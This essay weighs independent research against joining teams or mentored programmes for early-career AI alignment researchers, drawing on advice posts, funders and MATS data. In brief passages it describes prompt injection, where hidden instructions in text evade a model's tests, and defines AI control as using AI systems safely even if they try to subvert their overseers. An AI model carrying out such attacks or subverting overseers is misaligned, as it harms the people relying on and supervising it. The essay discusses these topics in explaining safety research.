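# Starting alone or joining a team: the debate over independent alignment research for early-career researchers

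## What independent research means and what the alternatives are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they don't. It includes experiments on existing models and mathematical or conceptual work on systems that nobody has built yet.

The field is young, and there is no standard route into it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, estimates that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) in 2022. A newcomer can pick a problem, find funding and work alone, or join experienced researchers and learn from them. Advisers disagree about which is better, partly because people use the word "independent" for quite different situations.

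### Two meanings of "independent"

In the narrow sense, an independent researcher is self-employed. They have no salary from an organisation and have to work out for themselves what to do each day and whether the work is useful to anyone. In the broad sense, an independent researcher is anyone who sets their own agenda, choosing the problem, the method and the standard of success.

Having no employer and choosing one's own research questions do not always go together. A fellow in a mentored programme (a fixed-term fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers) may have no employer and live on a stipend, yet spend the whole term on a question from the mentor's agenda. A doctoral student with a hands-off supervisor is in roughly the opposite position, with an income and an institutional home from the university and the freedom to work on almost anything.

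The dispute about early careers mostly concerns people who are independent in both senses, with no employer or supervisor and an agenda of their own. The usual example is John Wentworth, who left a job as a data scientist and has used grants to work on his own theory of agency. In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn cites him as someone who could persuade funders to support an agenda that no existing institution prioritized.

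### Five ways to begin

Hobbhahn names three default options: academia, a research job in industry, and independent research on a grant. Mentored programmes are now large enough to count as a fourth route, and many people begin part-time.

Researchers who work alone live on savings or grants. For years their usual funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was housed at EA Funds. By EA Funds' count, it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 the fund's managers announced its closure. Their lead explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders had multiplied, that the managers had competing work that seemed more valuable, and that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, brought legal complications. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance will go to existing applicants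 and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share the cost of grants. The successor at EA Funds, the *Transformative AI Fund*, takes applications from individuals and organisations at any time and lists $10,000 to $150,000 as its typical range, although its team thinks the field lacks organisations most.

An independent researcher chooses their own question, though a funder has to find it plausible, and gets no feedback by default. Hobbhahn advises people to write a plan of two or three pages before they start and send it to someone more senior, because no one will ask for it. The arrangement lasts as long as the funding does. He expects it to be temporary for most people, perhaps half a year, after which they use their new skills to apply to an institution.

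A mentored programme supplies much of what a lone researcher has to arrange. One of the best known is MATS, a non-profit that runs fellowships mainly in Berkeley and London. Its ten-week autumn 2026 cohort offered fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. For summer 2027 it offers $19,200, plus $24,000 for computing, for a term from 1 June to 20 August. Fellows typically settle the scope of a project with their mentor in the early weeks. In the twelve-week summer version, according to MATS (2026), they then check in regularly with the mentor and a research manager, a staff member who helps when a project stalls. They also complete two milestones, which in the past were a research plan and a poster. Some fellows join a research group instead of a single mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the UK AI Security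 Institute among the hosts, so a fellow there is more or less a member of an established team for the summer.

Although the initial term is short, over 80% of MATS fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months, with continued pay and mentorship. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy by then. Someone can therefore start under close supervision and be fairly independent within the year, which makes the programme hard to place on either side of the debate.

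A research contributor, often an engineer, carries out research whose direction other people have largely set. The employer may be an AI company, a non-profit, a government institute or a university. The job pays a salary, which is often high outside academia. 80,000 Hours puts the median pay of a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area at $222,000 in 2020 and thinks that AI roles often pay more. The job may be open-ended. Managers and colleagues see work in progress, so they can catch mistakes early, but how much a beginner learns depends on the team, and some alignment non-profits consist largely of fairly junior people.

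A PhD takes four to six years. The university usually pays a modest stipend, and outside funders sometimes help. For example, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, accepts applications for graduate study under its *Career development and transition funding*. The student and supervisor choose the topic together, and the student's say tends to grow over time. Feedback comes from the supervisor, other students and postdocs in the lab, and conference reviewers, but there can still be little of it. 80,000 Hours warns that a PhD involves long periods of working alone with very little supervision. In this respect, a PhD seems much like independent research. A good machine learning supervisor can also tell a student whether an experiment is sound but may have no view on whether the result matters for safety.

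The last route is part-time work alongside another job or a degree. The job provides an income, the researcher chooses the question, and feedback comes from anyone the researcher can persuade to read the results. This can last for years, and some people keep the job until they receive a grant so that they always have an income. Hobbhahn did independent research alongside his PhD for about a year before taking six months away from it to work on AI safety full-time. He considers master's and doctoral students the most obvious candidates for a short side project because they already have some research skills, even if they are new to the subject.

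### Leads, contributors and research taste

People who recommend different routes often have different jobs in mind. A research lead generates ideas, throws most of them out, and decides what to do when results come in. A research contributor mainly carries out ideas that someone else has chosen. 80,000 Hours says contributors in experimental work have to be very good programmers, while leads program less and need a stronger grasp of theory and better research taste. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, though contributors sometimes become leads without one. At some large AI companies, the boundary between the two jobs is increasingly blurred.

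Someone who works alone has to do a research lead's job from the first day. On a team, a new contributor can spend a year getting good at experiments while a more experienced person decides which ones to run. An independent beginner has to do both at once and also judge the results.

Research taste is the ability to judge, before anyone has done the work, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), describes it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Others also use the term for smaller decisions within a project, such as judging whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, or whether an experiment will settle a question. Taste is slow to acquire because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether a choice of problem was good. One shortcut Olah suggests is to write down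 a list of ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. The ratings are less reliable than real results, but a researcher can get far more of them.

Suppose a company tests its AI model against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. The model does well on the tests, but once it is in use, new kinds of attack that look nothing like the test set get through. One person might propose collecting several hundred more attacks and adding them to the tests. Another might want to find out why good scores on known attacks fail to predict resistance to new ones. Both projects could take months. The first will almost certainly produce something, though it may be out of date as soon as attackers change their methods. The second could explain the failure or could end without a clear answer, so choosing between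 them now is a judgement of taste.

The company's problem comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measured how much experienced people agree on such choices. The two proposals above are only illustrations. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. It was an estimated 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, which Baig and colleagues selected partly because one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

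An AI model wrote these proposals, and proposals by people might be easier to tell apart. Even so, the numbers are a reason not to assume that senior researchers have good taste and can pass it on. One mentor's quick opinion of an idea is weak evidence of its quality. A beginner may learn more from the mentor's reasons, and from hearing two experienced researchers argue, than from the mentor's score.

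### Research or upskilling

Hobbhahn thinks the most important question for anyone considering independent research is whether they want to do research at all. Research aims to add to or refine what people know, while upskilling aims to make the person more capable and need not produce anything new. The two overlap, since doing research is one way to get better at it. But when he advises people who say they want to do independent research, he often finds that they would rather understand and replicate existing work. He suggests that they work through a published curriculum, alone or with others.

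Many disputes about working alone depend on whether people mean research or upskilling. Suppose someone spends six months on a grant, reproduces four well-known papers and publishes nothing original. The grant failed as research, but it may have gone very well as upskilling, particularly if a team hires the person afterwards. A critic who says that beginners produce little on their own and a defender who says that they learn a lot could be talking about the same six months.

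Funders also distinguish independent research from career development, at least in some of their programmes. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a suitable career-grant applicant who has a recent physics PhD and wants to spend six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. This person would be self-employed and have no supervisor, but would mostly be studying. One past recipient, Bryce Cai, had funding for three to six months and planned to work through introductory safety projects. He dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, which led to a full-time job. Coefficient Giving presents him as a success story, which he is by the standard of a career grant, although he abandoned his research agenda.

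One drawback of upskilling alone is that, unlike a degree, it doesn't end with a certificate. Learners have to show their skills through code, a replication or a write-up that a stranger can check. This is one reason people who mainly want to learn end up calling their work research.

### When there is no team to join

Early-career researchers often cannot choose between working alone and joining a team, though advice on the subject tends to assume they can. 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting jobs in the field, and the shortage is hard to fix quickly because supervisors take years to train. Theoretical work has fewer posts than experimental work, especially for contributors. Training programmes are also competitive. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer 2026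 cohort. Many of those who reached the last stage took a test of the judgement that beginners hope to acquire. Strong doctoral programmes in machine learning are also hard to get into, since applicants to the top twenty probably need a couple of publications before they start.

Location also limits the choice, because most of the work is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with some in other university cities. One reader who replied to Hobbhahn's advice had become an independent researcher simply because they didn't want to move, at a time when few organisations would hire remote staff.

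The answer therefore depends on a person's alternatives. Someone with an offer from a good team is choosing between that team and working alone. If every team and programme has turned them down, the choice is between working alone and doing no alignment work, at least until the next round of applications, and a finding that team members do better than people who work alone helps them little with that decision. People in either position can also work part-time or look for collaborators. Hobbhahn considers the lack of posts one good reason to work independently for a while, as preparation for a later job. He also worries that independent research could become the standard answer for everyone the institutions have no room for, including people who would do badly at it and leave the field discouraged.

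## Arguments for starting alone

Some people recommend independent research even to those who could join a good team. Wentworth makes the best-known case for it in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), arguing that alignment suits people with no boss and no inherited agenda. Later writers add that outsiders are freer to criticise AI companies, and others value the practice in choosing problems. Hobbhahn's reasons are more practical and apply to more beginners.

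### A field without a paradigm

Wentworth begins with the claim that alignment is preparadigmatic. Researchers in a mature science share what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm: they roughly agree on what the open problems are, which methods are respectable and what would count as a solution. Wentworth thinks alignment has no such framework yet, so researchers lack a good way to pose the questions as well as the answers. Two researchers might disagree about nearly every experiment because one sees alignment as a matter of giving a model better feedback during training, while the other thinks that nobody can align anything until someone explains what it means for a system to have a goal.

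He concludes that the field needs new framings, since he is fairly sure the current ones won't be enough. People who work on an existing agenda have mostly accepted its framing, whereas independent researchers can decide for themselves what the key problems are and which tools to try. He therefore considers them a great fit for the work the field most needs.

The premise is hard to dispute in Wentworth's area, the theory of agency, which asks what it is for a system to pursue goals. tsvibt, who had worked on the alignment problem for about a decade, still called it pre-paradigm in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) and thought no one was close to knowing how to look for a solution. The premise is less convincing for research that tests models for dangerous capabilities, where people can often repeat each other's experiments and agree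 on the result, though they may not agree on whether it matters. The weak initial agreement that Baig and colleagues found among experienced researchers is roughly what one would expect in a field without shared standards.

People who agree that the field lacks a paradigm can still disagree about how to get one. One reader replied to Wentworth that researchers should make the field paradigmatic by solving concrete technical problems, so that others can judge the quality of the work. This reader feared that people would spend too long on research agendas and get little done. The reader also knew of respected researchers in another discipline who stayed away from AI safety because they found progress hard to measure, and thought that newcomers should look for a good supervisor, even one who works on something else, because intuitions take a long time to develop alone. Kuhn's history gives some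 support to the argument for concrete problems, because in his account a field often acquires its paradigm through a concrete achievement that others want to build on, such as Newton's work on light.

Wentworth has become more pessimistic about concrete work. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he wrote that his hope that the field would become paradigmatic was "basically dead", because most researchers had settled on easy problems instead of important ones. He illustrated this with two invented graduates. Alice spends a few months on how to extract the information a model holds, even when its sensors have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal for overseeing AI systems by having them argue with each other. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep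 paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

Alice and Bob are illustrations rather than evidence, and reviewers of the post disagreed about what to conclude from them. One thought that much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible, since people should favour problems they can make progress on. Another liked his diagnosis but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. In any case, Alice and Bob could both be independent researchers. Someone who has to show a funder results every six months is under at least as much pressure to choose an easy problem as an employee whose manager is willing to wait.

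Wentworth seems mostly right that junior employees work within someone else's framing. Chughtai, in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), written just before he joined a safety team at a leading AI company, expected anyone there who wasn't fairly senior to have most of their impact by speeding up an existing agenda. He also expected employees' opinions to drift towards those of the people around them, perhaps without their noticing. He points out that most of the promising agendas began outside the leading companies, which adopted them later. His example is AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, which Redwood Research pioneered. But Redwood is a team of researchers. Its success suggests that good ideas can come from outside the large companies, but it is only weak evidence for working alone. People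 who praise independent research may also have small teams in mind. One forum commenter who thought that most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organisations was counting teams of three or four.

A person who has avoided other people's framings may still have no good framing of their own. Wentworth quotes another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, as observing that most people who try to go in a direction no one has tried end up going in the most obvious one. Similarly, tsvibt describes newcomers who ask what alignment even is, because that is the easiest assumption to question, and miss what people in the field are trying to teach them. One beginner who commented on *Some advice on independent research* had wanted to do something entirely original but lacked the background to know what was new. The attempt was useful but discouraging, and the beginner put off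 doing more for a long time.

A good new framing also takes a lot of explaining. Wentworth cites Kuhn's description of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and often wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Independent alignment researchers similarly have to write at length about why their problem matters, why their tools might work and what success would look like, both to get paid and to get useful comments. This may take months that a member of a team would spend on research. Another independent researcher warned newcomers not to tie their self-worth to the forum where most of these discussions happen, because a good idea may attract little interest there.

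### Choosing a problem

Wentworth advises people to start by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. These questions are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs what the important problems in chemistry were and, about a week later, which important problems they were working on. He had to find other people to eat with after he asked why they were working on things they didn't think would lead to anything important.

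Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are or how their own work would help overcome them. In 2021 he guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly explain both would get a grant. He was mainly thinking of the Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, so those odds may no longer hold.

The questions are harder for a beginner, who can't yet know which problems are important and will find that experts disagree. Steven Byrnes, who began as a hobbyist and later became a full-time independent researcher, replied that he had at first aimed only for minor contributions, such as helpful comments on other people's posts. He thinks it makes sense to expect good answers from someone applying for a full-time grant, but not from someone starting to explore the field. Wentworth accepts that clear answers aren't strictly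 necessary and cites Byrnes as an example. A beginner could still write down provisional answers, if only to give more experienced people something specific to disagree with.

Wentworth's other main advice is to use knowledge that others in the field lack, which he calls using your Pareto frontier. Someone may know more about the combination of economics and biology than anyone else in alignment without being the field's best economist or best biologist. Wentworth himself has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He says people who know some programming and machine learning and read the same blogs as everyone else should still write up their ideas, but shouldn't be surprised if someone has already had them.

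A typical computer science graduate has little to gain from this advice, at least at first. A physicist or biologist changing careers may have an advantage if their unusual knowledge is relevant. One reader pointed out that although fewer alignment researchers probably know much about geology than about economics, economics would still be the better subject to learn.

Wentworth wrote his 2021 advice mainly for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant graduate-level education, though not necessarily a PhD. He hoped to attract somewhat older people with broader knowledge. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that making any headway on the hardest problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not the qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people, he came to think that nothing could replace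 years of technical study. One reviewer objected that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, so he may underestimate the people now entering the field. Still, his standard would exclude most early-career researchers.

### Problems that other people overlook

Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), gives a different reason to work on what most teams ignore. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release a system without solving them. Solving a legible problem could therefore do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai expects researchers and funders to neglect illegible problems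 too, and he considers making such a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

This depends on whether leaders hold back when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. If companies release their systems regardless, solving a legible problem mostly makes those systems safer. The commenter also suspected that people neglect many of these problems for good reason.

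Another commenter's agenda of this kind was to predict how companies will try to align their systems, work out how the attempt is most likely to fail, and explain this clearly enough that they avoid the mistake. The commenter considered this the best use of an independent researcher's time. It may well be for someone experienced, but a beginner would need to understand the companies' methods and persuade busy people to listen. A third commenter pointed out that someone could take a job at Anthropic and explain neglected problems to colleagues there, and Dai's case does not rule this out.

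People who choose neglected problems may end up independent whether or not they want to. tsvibt warns that they are less likely to find funding, research positions, mentors and collaborators, and suggests that they balance this by also doing some work that others find easier to understand. tsvibt says explicitly that the advice is not for people who mainly want a job, and adds that some readers may not be cut out for this research. In tsvibt's view, it is better to openly decline to make the sacrifice than to take a loosely related job and pretend that it addresses the hard problems.

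### Freedom to criticise AI companies

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes the most forceful recent case for independence in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers did a lot to advance AI capabilities while justifying the work as safety research, and that the community, himself included, was too afraid of powerful people to challenge this in public. Rereading an old forum post on the subject, he found that he had downvoted it, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He now hopes that a few people will become emotionally, socially and financially independent of the existing field, so that they can think clearly about what went wrong and help find a better paradigm.

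Chughtai writes that companies may restrict what employees say in public about AI safety, some much more than others, and that employees may also avoid saying things their colleagues would dislike. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to disparage it. Outside organisations can say openly that a company was wrong to release a model.

But working without an employer does not guarantee the independence that Ngo wants. By his account, the reluctance to criticise AI companies extended well beyond their own staff. A beginner who has six months of funding and hopes to work for an AI company afterwards has a reason to keep quiet, while someone with savings or a secure job in another field may be freer to speak. Outsiders also know less about the companies. Ngo's account relies partly on what he saw and heard inside DeepMind and OpenAI, so someone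 who had always worked alone could not have written it. For someone who wants to hold companies to account, working outside them probably matters more than working alone, and an outside evaluation group also provides colleagues.

### Ownership as training

Doing a lead's job from the start might be useful practice for anyone who wants to become a research lead, even if the first few projects go badly. A contributor to a team may go years without choosing a problem or deciding that a project has failed, because someone else sets the agenda.

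Hobbhahn says that in a conventional job or PhD, a supervisor might urge someone to drop a failing project, but independent researchers have to recognize when to stop themselves, and people often do so too late. He suggests asking how likely further work is to change the final decision about whether the project is worthwhile. He often drops an idea early because he can tell it wouldn't be worth much even if it succeeded.

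One independent researcher, who had quit a job and spent six months upskilling, argued in a forum comment that employers want people with experience of working independently. The commenter found it hard to imagine an organisation passing over a good applicant for someone with little evidence of independent work, just to get an employee who would follow orders. Learning to make one's own decisions should therefore help future engineers as well as future leads. But the commenter had no first-hand knowledge of companies such as DeepMind or Anthropic, and suspected that people are more productive in groups. The advice was meant to help people cope without colleagues, not to persuade them to prefer working alone.

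MATS Research found some evidence for the guess about employers in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior people to train newcomers, so they looked for people who needed little supervision and could set research agendas. For now, technical teams mostly want researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work.

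The interviews also revealed a serious drawback to working alone. Employers most trust the word of someone they know who has worked directly with the applicant, so a lone researcher may have the independence they want but nobody who can vouch for it.

A preference for independent people doesn't show that working alone makes people independent. Those who manage well without supervision may have been unusually capable to begin with. Making many decisions is also poor practice if one rarely finds out which of them were good. People can take responsibility for a problem and still have supervision. Chughtai considers a PhD a uniquely good place to develop research taste because it offers so much freedom. A doctoral student at least has a supervisor to ask.

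### When independence makes sense in practice

Hobbhahn gives five situations in which independent research can be a good choice, even though it would seem that hardly anyone should do it. He argues that people who can construct a good research agenda can often get a job at an institution that wants them to pursue it, and that people who can't yet do so are unlikely to produce good research alone unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.

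Working alone can make sense for a short side project if the person already has some research skills, and such a project can also help them move between fields. It can also make sense for someone with an agenda that no existing group prioritises, like Wentworth's. Hobbhahn mentions Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, as someone on a similar path. Hobbhahn thinks such people should eventually start mentoring others, because an agenda that is new and good enough to fund is probably worth more than one person's time.

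Independent research can also suit people who don't want a full-time job, perhaps because of family or other commitments. The shortage of jobs is another reason to work independently. Some people also prefer independence because they want flexibility, complete freedom in their research, or to live in a particular place, which was Byrnes's reason.

Only the neglected agenda gives much support to Wentworth's claim that independents can do something teams can't. The other four situations have more to do with a person's circumstances. Someone could accept all four as reasons to start alone and still think a good team, if there were one nearby, would be the better place to learn.

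### Which arguments apply to beginners

People with no research experience can reasonably work alone if they can't find a suitable position, can't move or can't work full-time. They may also want practice making their own decisions, although they will have to arrange feedback to learn much from it. These are reasons for a period of upskilling or a small project, and they apply even to a beginner who has no original view of the whole field.

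The arguments about new framings and neglected problems mostly apply to people who already have research skills or deep knowledge of another subject. Hobbhahn's short side project suits people who know how to do research but are new to alignment. Age is a poor guide to readiness. A 24-year-old with several years of serious mathematics may be better prepared than a 40-year-old who has never done a research project.

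Someone who is unsure about independent research can try it before committing. Wentworth suggests that a student apply for a grant for a summer project, partly to find out what else they need to learn. Under his post, a reader who had just quit a job and had about three years of savings proposed an eight-week trial. The reply was that eight weeks was short for doing anything, given the time needed to get started, and that 12 to 16 would be more appropriate. The reply also recommended writing up the process as well as the results, to make it less likely that a funder would wrongly reject a promising applicant.

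Another commenter proposed a test that involves spending a few days skimming several research agendas, reading the first pages of some of the papers they mention, and asking which approach looks most promising and where you could contribute most. The commenter thought that if all the approaches look the same to you, you probably shouldn't be an independent alignment researcher. For a beginner, that result might only mean it is too early to tell.

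## Arguments for learning under supervision first

A beginner who can't yet tell a promising research agenda from a poor one can keep reading or work with someone who already knows the difference. People who recommend supervision think most beginners develop this judgement much faster by learning from an experienced researcher than from their own failed projects. They also expect an unsupervised beginner's projects to be fairly poor.

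### Hobbhahn's paradox

In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn describes what he calls a perceived paradox, in which it seems that almost nobody should work alone. People who could do independent research well can often get hired, and people who couldn't will probably do it badly. Working alone also doesn't ensure that the second group learns the skills they lack, such as self-discipline and the ability to correct their own work.

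He guesses that a typical grant goes as follows. Someone excited about alignment writes a proposal that looks plausible to a funder with general knowledge of the field. The work starts well, then runs into bigger obstacles than expected. The researcher narrows the project, finds it still too ambitious, and spends the remaining time on a small part of the original question. As the money runs out, they publish what they have, get some positive feedback, feel dissatisfied and move on.

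This is an impression rather than a count of real grants, but it suggests where a supervisor would help. A supervisor who had tried similar work might have seen from the proposal that the project was too big, which the researcher in Hobbhahn's story discovers halfway through the grant.

The paradox's weakest assumption is that employers have room for good people. MATS has so few places for its applicants that it almost certainly turns away many who could do decent work.

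Employers may also have no interest in what a good researcher wants to study. Ryan Carey, who describes himself as a research lead, made this complaint in a 2024 comment on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He wrote that large funders mostly wanted proposals on a few topics, and that there might be no organisation working on anything close to a person's agenda. An academic post meant travelling, teaching a lot and earning far less than a research contributor. Small grants could take more than three months to apply for and lasted only a year. Part of him wanted to leave the field for a while. Adam Gleave, the post's main author, replied that there was huge demand for research leads in general, but that the people who hire and fund them often have narrow interests. He added that they might like a new idea if they understood it, but are too busy to study it without a strong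 sign that it is promising.

Employers can misjudge people too. L Rudolf L, who also replied to Carey, doubted that any quick test of research ability is comparable to a programming interview. People who select new researchers have to rely heavily on their own sense of which ideas are good, and that sense is better within their specialty. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the paradox implies.

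None of this helps someone who actually lacks the skills. But even a poor project can be good training, so that person's choice depends on whether they would learn faster with a supervisor.

### How often a beginner finds out

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan give the most detailed argument for learning under supervision first. Their post mainly presents the views of Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research non-profit. He is writing for people who want to become research leads, which he says typically takes around five years. He thinks a PhD should be the default for them, though it isn't the best preparation for most other jobs in AI safety.

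He argues that testing an idea by experiment could easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is. Someone who brings a mentor a new idea every week gets feedback on each one and can avoid spending months on dead ends.

A person working alone who tests ideas one at a time gets four results in two years, or one every six months. Someone who meets a mentor weekly, 50 weeks a year, gets feedback 100 times in the same period, 25 times as often. Meeting every other week provides feedback 50 times, and sharing a document for comments every three months provides it eight times.

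But a mentor's verdict is a prediction, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a learner wants to know whether one kind of idea succeeds more often than another, and each verdict is right with probability p. Random mistakes shrink the difference the learner sees to 2p − 1 times its true size. The number of cases needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so n verdicts are about as informative as n(2p − 1)² perfectly reliable results.

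| How often the mentor is right | Value of 100 weekly verdicts, in reliable results | Value of 50 fortnightly verdicts, in reliable results |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 64 | 32 |
| 75% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A hundred verdicts from a mentor who is right 75% of the time still give the learner about six times as much information as finishing four projects alone. If the mentor is right 60% of the time, they give no more than the four projects. Real mentors may be close to 60%. Baig and colleagues measured 53% agreement among experienced researchers before discussion. If the researchers make independent mistakes, that fits an accuracy of about 62%, which would make 100 verdicts about as informative as six finished projects.

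The table leaves out some advantages of supervision. Supervised beginners also run experiments, so they get a mentor's verdicts in addition to their own results. A lone beginner's results aren't perfectly reliable, because a good idea can fail due to a programming mistake that a mentor might notice.

The formula also treats mistakes as random, which overlooks the danger of a consistent bias. A mentor might always undervalue theory, or always favour the method that made their own career. Further verdicts would then repeat the same mistake, and the learner would pick up the bias along with the skill. Gleave's remedy is to learn to predict the judgement and reasoning of as many good researchers as possible, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. He expects good students to end up disagreeing with their advisers, and congratulates them when they do.

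Gleave makes an exception for fields with fast experiments, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. If an experiment takes a week, a lone researcher can get about 100 results in two years. A supervised student gets about as many verdicts from a mentor in that time, but experimental results are usually better evidence. Gleave thinks having no mentor may be only a modest disadvantage in these fields. The disadvantage is much larger where an idea takes months to implement or there is nothing to measure, as in a lot of theoretical work. This is a problem for Wentworth's argument, because he most wants independent researchers to work on the theory of agency.

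A beginner can get fast results and still not know whether the question was worth asking. For example, they could run 100 clean experiments on a small model and learn a lot about which experiments work without finding out whether any of them matter for larger systems.

### How much supervision is enough

Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of feedback every other week, though he says some are exceptionally quick at learning alone. He doesn't think comments on a document every three months are likely to be enough. An hour every other week comes to about 50 hours over two years, which is a small part of a senior researcher's time, and the learner doesn't have to be an employee to get it. Much of the feedback argument therefore doesn't apply to someone on a grant who can arrange this.

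People disagree about how many researchers can arrange such mentoring. Gleave thinks mentors' time is scarce because few people can both teach others to judge ideas and spend enough hours doing so. A commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* disagreed, pointing to the number of mentors who sign up for programmes like MATS, and thought that a great many people would gladly give 30 minutes a week, which is Gleave's minimum. Another commenter replied that these mentorships last a limited time, while developing good taste probably takes the several years that a PhD provides. MATS now partly addresses this by continuing to arrange mentoring during its six- to twelve-month extension.

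The willing mentors mostly work with people who have already passed a selection process. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each cohort has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. That is a very good ratio for the fellows, but it doesn't help rejected applicants. A beginner outside a programme has to find a mentor by writing to people. Hobbhahn warns that senior researchers are busy and that beginners shouldn't expect very detailed feedback on a first plan. He thinks joining a programme on the right subject is almost surely better than working alone, and he advises people to apply even when they think their chances are low.

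Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, called alignment "mentorship-constrained" and told people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. He suggested a professor's lab or an internship at an AI company. Since most of the best researchers weren't working on alignment yet, he thought the best mentor might be someone outside the field who would be excited to supervise alignment-relevant work. He said people occasionally do great work without a mentor and encouraged anyone keen to try it, but only on research with fast feedback.

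A mentor from outside AI safety may give reliable weekly feedback on whether a project will work but none on whether the result would matter for safety. Gleave sees the same gap in ordinary PhDs and suggests filling it with safety conferences and workshops, an internship, or desk space at a safety research hub. An independent researcher could do most of these things too.

### The warning against purely conceptual work

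Ngo was most critical of the kind of research that beginners can most easily do alone. He had met many junior researchers who wanted to do "conceptual research", which meant thinking about alignment at a high level without running experiments or proving theorems. He told them to assume that such work is useless until it is turned into code or proofs, and that they would have to do this themselves. He made an exception for threat modelling, which tries to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe, but found most of that too vague as well. He thought a senior researcher with intuitions from years of hands-on work might be able to step back and think mostly about high-level solutions, but a junior who planned to do so would predictably drift away from anything useful.

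Under this advice, Wentworth's theory of agency is a poor place for most people to start. Ngo listed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts, among the research directions that newcomers overrate. He still thought that partial successes in alignment theory could matter a lot, because scientific ideas often turn out to be unexpectedly connected. But he thought such work takes exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and some philosophical intuition.

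Three years later, Ngo hoped that a few people would become independent of the field and help find a better paradigm. The two positions are compatible if those few already have the hands-on experience he asked for in 2023, as he does. Reading the later essay as advice to a new graduate would be a mistake.

In 2023, he advised people who want to learn by themselves to replicate papers and work through a guide to interpretability. Replication gives quick feedback because they can compare their results with the published ones. He also thought that people from physics and mathematics spend too long on theoretical foundations, since first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to get started in deep learning and coding skill matters more.

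### Models, computing power and unpublished results

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by a safety researcher who left a doctorate in Germany, lists three advantages that AI companies have over outsiders. Companies have far more computing power. They have models whose internals nobody else can examine, including some unreleased ones. Their staff also hear straight away which safety problems have come up and what evidence would change a decision-maker's mind, whereas an academic may invent a problem, decide that it is important and spend years on it.

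All three would apply at least as strongly to someone working alone at home. The lack of information is probably the hardest to get around, because researchers know when they need more computing power but may not learn for a long time that a company has already solved their problem without publishing the solution. Ngo similarly thought that concrete proposals influence AI companies' behavior much more effectively than general appeals, but that outsiders rarely know enough about what happens inside the companies to make such proposals.

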